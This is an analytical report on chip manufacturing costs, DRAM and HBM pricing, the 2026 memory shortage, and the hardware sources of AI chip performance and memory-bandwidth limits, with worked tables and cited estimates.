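In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) writes that wafer cost per unit of area is rising faster than density because manufacturing has become more complex. Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights who had defended Moore's law for more than 40 years, concludes that shrinking transistors no longer lowers costs, and that manufacturers now do it to make chips more valuable. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that cost per transistor was still falling on TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre nodes.

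SemiAnalysis had earlier been more pessimistic. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer. The densest version of N3E fit 56 percent more logic, so a dollar bought about 15 percent more transistors, which they called the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years. The faster versions cost the same or more per transistor. A typical mixed chip became only 1.3 times denser, so its cost per transistor stayed about the same.

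Much of the disagreement depends on which circuits are counted. Most estimates for N3E show logic transistors getting cheaper, which supports the 2024 claim. Whole chips also contain SRAM and analog circuits, which barely shrank, so Hutcheson's view fits whole N3E chips better, at least when each node is priced as it was when new. Patel and colleagues wrote more than a year before volume production of N2 began, so their claim about N2 was a forecast. It holds only if the lowest price estimates are correct.

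Hutcheson writes about the cost of a wafer, while most published estimates are of the price, which includes TSMC's profit. Production costs have certainly risen. Patel and Ahmad calculated that TSMC spent 38 to 55 percent more to build each unit of monthly capacity for N3 than for N5. But TSMC can also raise prices on a node whose production cost hasn't changed, as the increase in N5 prices suggests, and demand now makes this easier. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) describes a shortage of N3 wafers even at 160,000 to 175,000 a month. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports planned increases of 5 to 10 percent on advanced nodes in 2027, plus a premium of 10 to 15 percent for customers who want extra capacity for data-centre chips. These increases would make transistors on existing nodes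 more expensive.

These figures exclude the fixed cost of designing a chip and making its masks, the templates for printing it. Patel and Ahmad point out that this cost has risen sharply, so a company has to sell more chips before a new node pays off. A company that sells few chips may pay more per transistor on N3 even where the wafer cost per transistor is lower.

### Did costs stop falling at 28 nanometres?

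A more radical claim is that costs stopped falling about a decade earlier. At the IEDM conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google said that cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre node. Or-Bach, who reported this in Semiconductor Digest, had made the same argument in 2014 and runs a company that develops ways to stack circuits in layers as an alternative to shrinking them. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's graph, in which 100 million transistors at later nodes cost the same as at 28 nanometres, or slightly more.

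Apple's phone processors allow a rough check. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, estimated that a wafer cost $5,000 for the 28-nanometre A7 chip of 2013 and $18,000 at 3 nanometres. Samsung made the A7, so the $5,000 figure is only a stand-in for what Apple paid. The A7 had about a billion transistors, and Bajarin puts all of Apple's phone processors between 80 and 125 square millimetres. Dividing each wafer price by the wafer's area of 70,686 square millimetres, and then by the chip's number of transistors per square millimetre, gives the silicon cost per transistor, ignoring bad dies and the unusable edge of the wafer.

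| Apple chip | Node | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A7 (2013) | 28 nm | $5,000 | 8–12.5 million | $5.70–8.80 |
| A12 (2018) | N7 | $10,000 | 83 million | $1.70 |
| A14 (2020) | N5 | $13,495 | 134 million | $1.42 |
| A17 Pro (2023) | N3B | $18,000 | 183 million | $1.39 |

On these figures, cost per transistor fell by 21 to 28 percent a year from 2013 to 2018, as fast as in Flamm's historical record. It then fell by about 9 percent a year until 2020 and by 2 percent in total over the next three years. That 2 percent drop is smaller than the uncertainty in the prices. With the Information Network's price for N3, cost would have risen by 8 percent instead.

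If the cost per transistor had stayed flat from 28 nanometres to N3B, an N3B wafer would cost more than $70,000, and no published estimate is close to that. Shah's graph may include other costs, or it may be based on a model rather than on prices, as earlier graphs of rising costs were. According to Cadence's blog, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM noted at an IEDM conference in the 2010s that those earlier graphs all came from a single modelled report by the consultancy IBS. There is better evidence that costs stopped falling around 2020.

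SRAM has become more expensive per bit, even on the lowest estimate of the N2 wafer price. From N5 to N2, the density of complete memory blocks rose 1.15-fold, from about 33 to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, while the wafer price rose at least 1.6-fold. The silicon for a gigabyte of SRAM cost about $46 on N5, at $13,495 per wafer, and costs $65 to $89 on N2.

### The price of DRAM since 1957

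Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analysed two records of memory prices. In the first, collected by the computer scientist John McCallum, the price per gigabyte fell by 36 percent a year from 1957 to 2018, or tenfold every five years. (DRAM chips went on sale only around 1970, so the earliest prices must be for other kinds of memory.) In the second, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, the price fell by 33 percent a year from 1991 to 2019. Bergal cautions that the two records may not be independent, since one could draw on the other.

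In both records, the decline in prices slowed around 2010. Prices then fell by 15 percent a year in McCallum's data and by 12 percent a year in the Objective Analysis data. At those rates, a tenfold reduction takes 14 to 18 years.

Slower density growth can explain most of this break. If the cost of a square millimetre of DRAM stays the same, the price per bit falls only as fast as density rises. The price then falls 36 percent a year only if density doubles about every 19 months, which is close to the 18 months that Patel and colleagues give for DRAM's best years. Density has doubled only every five to six years since 2016, which would lower the price by 11 to 13 percent a year. The price fell by almost exactly that much in the Objective Analysis data and by slightly more in McCallum's.

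Short-term swings make the recent trend hard to measure. Patel and colleagues write that the price of DRAM fell tenfold in the decade to 2024, or about 21 percent a year. But they also write that 16-gigabit chips cost about $3 per gigabyte in 2024, roughly the same as when they first appeared eight years earlier, after rising to nearly $5 in between.

### Why HBM costs more per bit

HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DDR5 memory in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, even though both use the same kind of cell. The largest single reason is that an HBM chip is about twice the size of a standard DDR chip with the same capacity. Each chip in an HBM stack needs space for more than 1,200 signal wires that run vertically through the stack. The manufacturer therefore gets about half as many bits from each wafer, which accounts for a factor of two in the cost difference.

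Stacking accounts for much of the rest. A manufacturer has to align 8 or 12 chips, each with thousands of connections, and a mistake can ruin the whole stack. If each chip joins the stack successfully 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-chip stacks, 89 percent of 12-chip stacks and 85 percent of 16-chip stacks will work. At 97 percent, only 61 percent of 16-chip stacks would work. The chips also have to meet stricter limits on heat and electrical performance, so fewer qualify.

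Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. They attribute the rise to the growing difficulty of manufacturing and packaging HBM as stacks hold more chips and the chips get denser. The price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth between 2022 and 2025.

Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. A price includes the seller's profit, and AI companies were competing for a limited supply of HBM in those years. The DDR4 figures cover just three years of a market whose prices swing widely. Ma and Patterson acknowledge that all memory prices surged in 2026, but they expect HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging in the long run. The doubled chip area and taller stacks are some reason to expect HBM to stay expensive, but they don't prove that its price must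 keep rising.

### Memory's share of AI chip costs

Epoch AI has estimated what it costs to make chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each chip, it adds up the cost of the logic dies, the HBM, the advanced packaging that joins them, and auxiliary parts such as the substrate and power delivery. It estimates the logic cost from wafer prices, the number of dies per wafer and the yield. It then multiplies the cost per chip by the number of chips made each quarter.

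| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Range for late 2025, this component uncertain | Range for late 2025, all at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

Epoch AI calculates the first range by varying the cost of one component within its 90 percent interval while holding the others at their medians. For the second, it sets that component at one end of its interval and all the others at the opposite end. Memory's share in early 2024 was 48 to 56 percent on the narrower range and 42 to 62 percent on the wider one. The wider ranges for the two dates overlap, but their extremes require an unlikely combination of errors. An error in the method would also tend to shift both estimates in the same direction,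 so the increase in memory's share is more certain than its level at either date. In 2024, Patel and colleagues similarly put HBM at more than half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 and more than 60 percent for its successor, Blackwell.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Companies do not report how many of each chip they make, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue and average selling prices. The figures cover only the cost of producing the chips and, as Epoch AI notes, leave out servers, networking, cooling and buildings. They also leave out the chip designer's profit, so memory makes up a smaller share of what a buyer pays than of the production cost.

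Designers also put more memory in each chip, so the rising share does not by itself show that memory became more expensive per gigabyte. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the 141 gigabytes in its H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

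Given these shares, the dispute over transistor costs matters little to the total cost of an AI chip's components. If the cost of logic dies had halved by late 2025, that total would have been only 6 or 7 percent lower, and a rise of just over 10 percent in the price of HBM would have cancelled the saving.

### What has limited the supply of AI chips?

By the same estimates, packaging was the scarcest component from late 2024 to early 2025. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that mounts logic and HBM side by side on an interposer. TSMC then expanded that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and HBM became the tightest limit in 2025. By the second half of that year, the four designers were using almost the entire world supply of HBM. Epoch AI expects this limit to last through 2027, and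 reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

Logic wafers were less of a constraint. The four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. This is changing as Nvidia moves to N3 with its Rubin processors. Epoch AI expected logic to become scarcer, and the N3 shortage in 2026 is consistent with that. Packaging is also in short supply again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that the wait for packaging equipment has grown to eight months.

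### The 2026 memory shortage

DRAM makers' revenue rose from $97.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $154.7 billion in the second, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that bit shipments grew only modestly, so most of the increase came from higher prices, and that the makers' inventories fell to historic lows. Revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), nearly double its level six months earlier. If bit shipments grew by 10 percent over those six months, the average price per bit rose about 1.8-fold, which would undo roughly four years of decline at the rate of the 2010s.

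Price increases have since slowed. TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter, and 15 to 20 percent for all DRAM including HBM. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the volume, and makers of PCs and phones can't absorb much more. Some reports give larger increases. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) lists about 80 percent for the second quarter, 40 percent for the third and 20 percent for the fourth. The third-quarter figure is hard to reconcile with revenue growth of 24.5 percent, unless it applies to only part of the market.

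TrendForce expects the price of ordinary DRAM to rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These increases compound to 8 to 31 percent over the year. TrendForce also expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, 288 gigabytes of HBM4, as much HBM as a B300 carries, would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

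Sources disagree about DRAM supply in the coming months. TrendForce expects DRAM makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter as they expand capacity and move to newer nodes. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. Both could be right if the makers are cutting deliveries to ordinary buyers to serve cloud companies. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes a similar shift of capacity from PC memory to servers.

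TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will rise from 47 percent of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would then fall by about 9 percent in 2027. That seems unlikely during a rapid expansion of AI data centres, so the 68 percent is probably too high.

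### Slow density growth or high demand?

The immediate cause of the 2026 price jump was demand. Cloud companies signed multi-year agreements for memory and then ordered additional server modules. HBM made the shortage worse because each gigabyte of it takes up about as much wafer area as two gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so a manufacturer that moves wafers to HBM produces fewer bits in total. Slow density growth did not cause the jump. DRAM density kept rising, and it changes far too slowly to double the industry's revenue in two quarters.

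Sharp price swings are also normal in this industry. Memory makers build factories when prices are high, the factories open at about the same time a few years later, and prices collapse. Patel and colleagues trace this cycle back 50 years. The number of manufacturers has shrunk from more than 20 in the mid-1990s to a few large ones. Patel and colleagues put the three leaders' combined share at more than 95 percent in 2024, but it was down to about 87 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT had almost 10 percent of the market in the second quarter of that year.

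Slow density growth has made it harder for memory manufacturers to meet new demand. When density doubled every two years, a manufacturer could double its output from the same number of wafers by moving to the next node. At the present pace, two years of progress yields only about 1.3 times as many bits. Had density kept doubling, the same factories could have produced roughly 55 percent more memory after two years than they do now, which might have absorbed much of the new demand. Manufacturers now have to build new factories to increase supply substantially, and that takes years.

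Prices could fall steeply once those factories open, as they have after earlier shortages. But a glut only lowers prices towards the cost of production, and the cost of ordinary DRAM can't fall much faster than 11 to 13 percent a year as long as its density doubles every five to six years. HBM would get cheaper too, but it would still need twice as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM.

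## How have AI chips improved faster than transistor density?

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. TSMC's logic density has been doubling only about every six years since 2020, and transistors have hardly become cheaper. Chip designers made up the difference by adding circuits built only for matrix arithmetic, using numbers with fewer bits, and putting more silicon in each package. The gains from the first two will be hard to repeat, and adding silicon makes each package more expensive.

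### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that take a larger share of spending therefore count for more. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doubling the operations per second by halving the number of bits doesn't change the result.

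SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits per operation, that is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second, or 0.61 trillion per dollar at the chip's 2025 price of $26,000. The average per dollar for all chips sold rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

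Nearly all of this growth came from buyers moving from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation, Blackwell. Until mid-2024, most spending went to the H100, and price-performance rose only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched. Epoch AI calculated a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year for the overall trend by resampling the 12 quarters. Resampling doesn't account for the next generation coming early or late, so the real uncertainty about the trend is larger.

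But a longer comparison gives the same rate. GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that it is 37 times as cost-effective, or an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years.

The prices are rough because most AI chips have no list price, and Epoch AI uses one typical price for each chip except the H100. Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes them look cheap compared with Nvidia's chips, whose prices include a large profit.

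Peak performance is also an unreliable guide to useful work. The peak speed of Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, is 2.27 times that of the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that the B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast as the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and an image classifier 1.85 times as fast. The B200's gain in generating text was larger than its peak speed suggests. SemiAnalysis measured 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens (pieces of words) per second as on an H100 when both ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for this kind of work that includes memory and communication between chips. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index,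 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From the P100 to Blackwell Ultra

A chip's speed is a product of factors:

Operations per second = transistors per mm² × silicon area × clock speed × operations per transistor per cycle

Shorter numbers raise the last factor because circuits that handle them need fewer transistors. A useful comparison of two chips therefore starts with numbers of the same length and then adds the gain from shortening them.

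Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) gives the figures for the P100. For Blackwell Ultra, the processor in GB300, Nvidia publishes 208 billion transistors on two dies of the largest printable size, and peak speeds of 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its area and clock speed in the table are estimates. Readly (2024) puts the largest printable die at about 858 square millimetres and considers anything above 800 practically at the limit, so the table uses 1,600 for the pair. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* describes Blackwell's clock speed as similar to the H100's, which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists at up to 1.98 gigahertz, so the table uses 1.9. At that speed, Blackwell Ultra's 640 matrix units, each doing 1,024 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, would do about 2,500 trillion operations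 per second, half the published 8-bit speed.

| Factor | P100 (2016) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Ratio | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2 | 25% |
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2.6 | 15% |
| Clock speed | 1.48 GHz | 1.9 GHz | 1.3 | 4% |
| 16-bit operations per cycle, per million transistors | 0.94 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | – | – | 6.0 | 27% |
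| Operations per second | 21.2 trillion | 15,000 trillion | 708 | 100% |

Transistor density rose about 20 percent a year, while operations per second more than doubled each year. Density accounts for a quarter of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the percentage shares of factors that multiply together add up.

On Epoch AI's measure, the 708-fold gain falls to 177-fold because the numbers are a quarter as long. The figure of 200 matches a slower version of the P100 for ordinary servers, which Nvidia (2016) lists at 18.7 trillion operations per second. On Epoch AI's measure, the change of number format contributes only a factor of 1.5, and density's share of the gain rises to about a third. Shorter numbers therefore explain little of the growth in Epoch AI's price-performance figures, although they explain much of the growth in the speeds that Nvidia advertises.

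Some of the density gain also came from Nvidia adding more cache, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. Blackwell has about 130 million per square millimetre on nearly the same process, and two and a half times as much shared cache as the H100.

### Matrix units and short numbers

Most of the 6.8-fold gain in operations per transistor comes from the matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explains the gain in terms of energy, which limits how many circuits can run at once. Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. According to Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process that he uses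 as a standard. A multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules. It counts as two operations, so each operation takes almost 16 picojoules in total, nearly all of it overhead.

Nvidia introduced its matrix unit in 2017. One instruction multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead still uses 30, so each operation uses 1.1 picojoules, about a fourteenth as much as before.

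Figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) imply that matrix units brought a gain of about 7.5 times, close to the 6.8 in the table. The H100, which has matrix units, does 16-bit matrix arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The P100, which had none, did 16-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 32-bit, and dividing 15 by 2 gives 7.5.

Shorter numbers save energy mainly in multiplication. The circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication by hand, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The energy used in addition falls only in proportion to the length. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move.

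A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and simply rounding a neural network's weights to 16 values makes the network much less accurate. Nvidia's 4-bit format avoids much of this loss by giving every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so that the available values cover the range the group uses. The scale factor adds half a bit per number. Nvidia says accuracy is often within about 1 percent of the 8-bit format's.

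### Dally's breakdown of the gains since 2012

Dally has published two breakdowns of how AI chips have improved, both starting from a 2012 chip that Nvidia designed for graphics and scientific computing. The later one comes from a talk in Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

| Factor | 2012 to the H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× | about 13× (implied) |
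| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die area | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. It doubles the speed only if a developer has first set two of every four weights in the network to zero. Epoch AI's figure for Blackwell Ultra excludes this speedup.

Dally attributes only a threefold gain to manufacturing, although transistor density rose about tenfold in the same period. Nvidia lists the K40, a 2012-generation chip, at 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, or 13 million per square millimetre. Dally's figure is lower because he measures manufacturing progress by performance per watt, which has risen more slowly than density since Dennard scaling ended.

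Nvidia also raised the power, from 235 watts in the K40 to 1,200 in Blackwell, which Dally doesn't list separately. If all the listed gains are measured by energy, some must therefore be smaller than stated. The factor for number formats is also imprecise. In the talk, Dally describes gains of 4, 4 and almost 4 from three halvings, which would multiply to nearly 64 instead of 32. The Next Platform split the earlier thousandfold gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to number formats and 100 to architecture. Going from 32 to 8 bits gives a factor of 4 when counting bits and 16 when counting the energy of multiplication. The manufacturing process accounts for a small part of the gains in every version, but the exact split among the other factors depends partly on how they are counted.

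### What changed between the H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips both use versions of the same TSMC process, so almost none of the improvement between them came from a new node. By Epoch AI's measure, the Blackwell GB300 has 3.8 times the performance of an H100. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of 2, and faster 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre accounts for 1.3. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from matrix units that Nvidia tuned for 4-bit numbers.

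Doubling the silicon should not improve price-performance if the price doubles too. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* predicted that Blackwell would cost twice as much as its predecessor because it uses twice the silicon. But Epoch AI's figures imply that GB300 costs only about 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price, so buyers pay about 17 percent less per square millimetre. That part of the price-performance gain came from Nvidia's pricing, and Nvidia could reverse it.

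The 4-bit gain helps only users who can work with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* notes that Nvidia accepted slower 8-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic and 200 watts more power use to achieve it. GB300 runs 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which many developers use for training, at the same speed as GB200, the previous Blackwell version. For that work, GB300 gives about 1.55 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, less than GB200's 1.76. If GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, overall price-performance rose about 2.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, rather than 2.5-fold.

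### Which gains can designers repeat?

Density and transistor speed still improve with each node, but slowly. Logic became 1.92 times denser and 1.36 times faster from N5 to N2, according to TSMC, for a combined gain of 2.6 times. The price of a wafer rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. A designer who only moved an old design to the new process would therefore have gained 3 to 9 percent a year in performance per dollar of logic silicon.

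Designers can also keep adding silicon. Each die is already as large as can be printed, so Nvidia has to join more dies in one package, and each additional die costs about as much as the last. Power also rises: Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, compared with the P100's 300, and gives off 1.8 times as much heat per square millimetre. Larger packages make each chip faster and can speed up communication, but they do little to improve performance per dollar.

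Matrix units provided a one-time gain. Dally puts the instruction overhead in current chips at about 11 percent, so removing it would save only about a tenth of the energy. There is also little room left to shorten numbers. Designers have halved their length three times since 2012, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would take them to a single bit. Dally says chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that compression can store a number in less than one bit on average. But the saving shrinks with each step, because the chip still has to add up the products at higher precision and the scale factors take up a larger share of the storage. If scale factors still add half a bit per number, going from 4 bits to 2 would save 44 percent of the memory instead of half.

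People at Nvidia have underestimated architecture before. In a 2011 keynote for the company, Keckler expected each new process generation to bring at best 1.4 times the capability at the same power, compared with the doubling of the past (Keckler, 2011). This was a good forecast of manufacturing, since three or four generations at 1.4 give a factor of 2.7 to 3.8, and Dally's figure for the process is 3. But Nvidia's chips gained far more than that from number formats, matrix units and sparsity, none of which was in the forecast. It would therefore have been badly wrong to list the known techniques in 2011 and conclude that they were nearly exhausted. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports Dally's view that every new processor now depends on newly invented ingredients, where engineers once relied on smaller transistors.

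This record gives good reason to expect some further gains, though probably not at the old rate. Chips designed for graphics wasted most of their energy when they ran neural networks. The largest improvements came from removing that waste, and much less of it is left. The recent gains also seem to owe less to new ideas. By Dally's figures, the fivefold improvement from the H100 to Blackwell came from using twice the silicon, numbers half as long and a slightly better manufacturing process, though making 4-bit numbers accurate enough did take invention. Dally said in the talk that "some of the easy things have been mined", but he still sees room for "a bunch of doublings".

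One of Nvidia's research chips performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on 4-bit numbers, nine times as many as Blackwell Ultra at its peak. But the chip covered only 0.153 square millimetres, and it was that efficient only when half its inputs were zero and it ran at its lowest voltage, which makes transistors slow. A product built to run that way would need much more silicon to reach the same speed.

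### Energy per operation

Dividing a chip's maximum power by its peak speed gives the energy it uses per operation, including the energy for everything else the chip does at the same time.

| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 W | 14 pJ | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 0.71 pJ | 0.35 pJ | – |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 0.44 pJ | 0.22 pJ | 0.11 pJ |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 0.56 pJ | 0.28 pJ | 0.09 pJ |

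From the P100 to Blackwell Ultra, the energy of a 16-bit operation fell 25-fold, or by a factor of 1.43 a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and its *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 percent in 2026. But nearly all the improvement came before 2023. From the H100 to the B200, efficiency at the same number length rose 1.6-fold in about two years, or 26 percent a year, and Blackwell Ultra lost some of that gain in exchange for faster 4-bit arithmetic. In actual training runs, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found the B200 only 32 percent more energy-efficient than the H200.

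Making arithmetic more efficient also saves less as moving data begins to use most of the energy. On Dally's standard process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, reading 32 bits from a small SRAM takes 5, and reading them from DRAM on another chip takes 640. Even in a research accelerator that Nvidia designed to keep data close to the arithmetic units, arithmetic used only 47 percent of the energy, so halving that would have saved less than a quarter of the total.

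## How does slow memory growth limit AI systems?

Memory limits AI systems mostly when they generate text. For every token it produces, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, and current chips can do the arithmetic far faster than the weights arrive. Training and prompt reading are limited more by arithmetic speed, because they use each weight many times per read. A dollar spent on AI chips buys only about twice the memory bandwidth it bought in 2016. AI companies have compensated mainly by buying much more memory and linking more chips together.

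### The roofline rule

A chip can do only so many operations per second, and its memory can deliver only so many bytes per second. The roofline rule says which of the two limits a calculation:

Attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves from memory. Attainable speed rises linearly with intensity up to the critical intensity, then stays constant. The critical intensity is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth.

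Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 of these chips, or 8 terabytes per second per chip. The critical intensity is therefore 5,000 ÷ 8 = 625 operations per byte. A calculation with an intensity of 100 operations per byte can run at no more than 800 trillion operations per second, 16 percent of the peak.

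### Decode for one user

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and it can't start on a token until it has finished the one before.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. The weights occupy 70 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers, so they fit easily into Blackwell Ultra's 288 gigabytes of HBM. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires 140 billion operations. The chip also has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token, which gives an intensity of only 2 operations per byte.

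Reading the weights takes 70 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or 8.75 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes 0.028 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would gain almost nothing. Storing the weights as shorter numbers speeds up decode even when the arithmetic units are mostly idle, because there is less data to read. With 4-bit numbers, the reading time would halve and the limit would rise to 229 tokens per second.

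Speculative decoding is another way around the limit. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, reading its weights only once. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold for decode with a fixed number of users.

### Many users and the KV cache

A chip can also process the next token for many users in one pass, which engineers call batching. One read of the weights serves everybody in the batch, so the intensity for Llama 3 70B is twice the number of users. It reaches 625 at about 312 users. Adding users barely slows the others until that point, after which arithmetic is the limit and each new user slows everyone down.

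That calculation leaves out the stored context. For every token so far, a model keeps numbers called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This store is the KV cache, and the chip reads all of it for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size:

Bytes per user = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens of context × bytes per number

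Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token of context, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which takes 163,840 bytes across the model at 8 bits per number.

Batching does not help with the cache, because each user normally has a separate one. In this model, eight parts of the attention calculation each do one multiplication and one addition with every stored number, which makes 16 operations per byte regardless of the number of users. The table shows the effect on one Blackwell Ultra chip, assuming full bandwidth and no other use of the memory.

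| Context (tokens) | Cache per user | Ceiling for a single user | Users who fit in memory | Total output, memory full | Peak arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.67 GB | 113 tokens/s | 324 | 9,000 tokens/s | 27% |
| 32,768 | 5.4 GB | 106 tokens/s | 40 | 1,120 tokens/s | 5% |
| 131,072 | 21.5 GB | 87 tokens/s | 10 | 280 tokens/s | 3% |

A long context slows a single user only moderately, but it greatly reduces the number of users a chip can serve. It also raises the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, from 312 users to about 1,090 with 1,000 tokens of context. Above roughly 1,400 tokens, arithmetic never becomes the limit, because reading each additional user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic.

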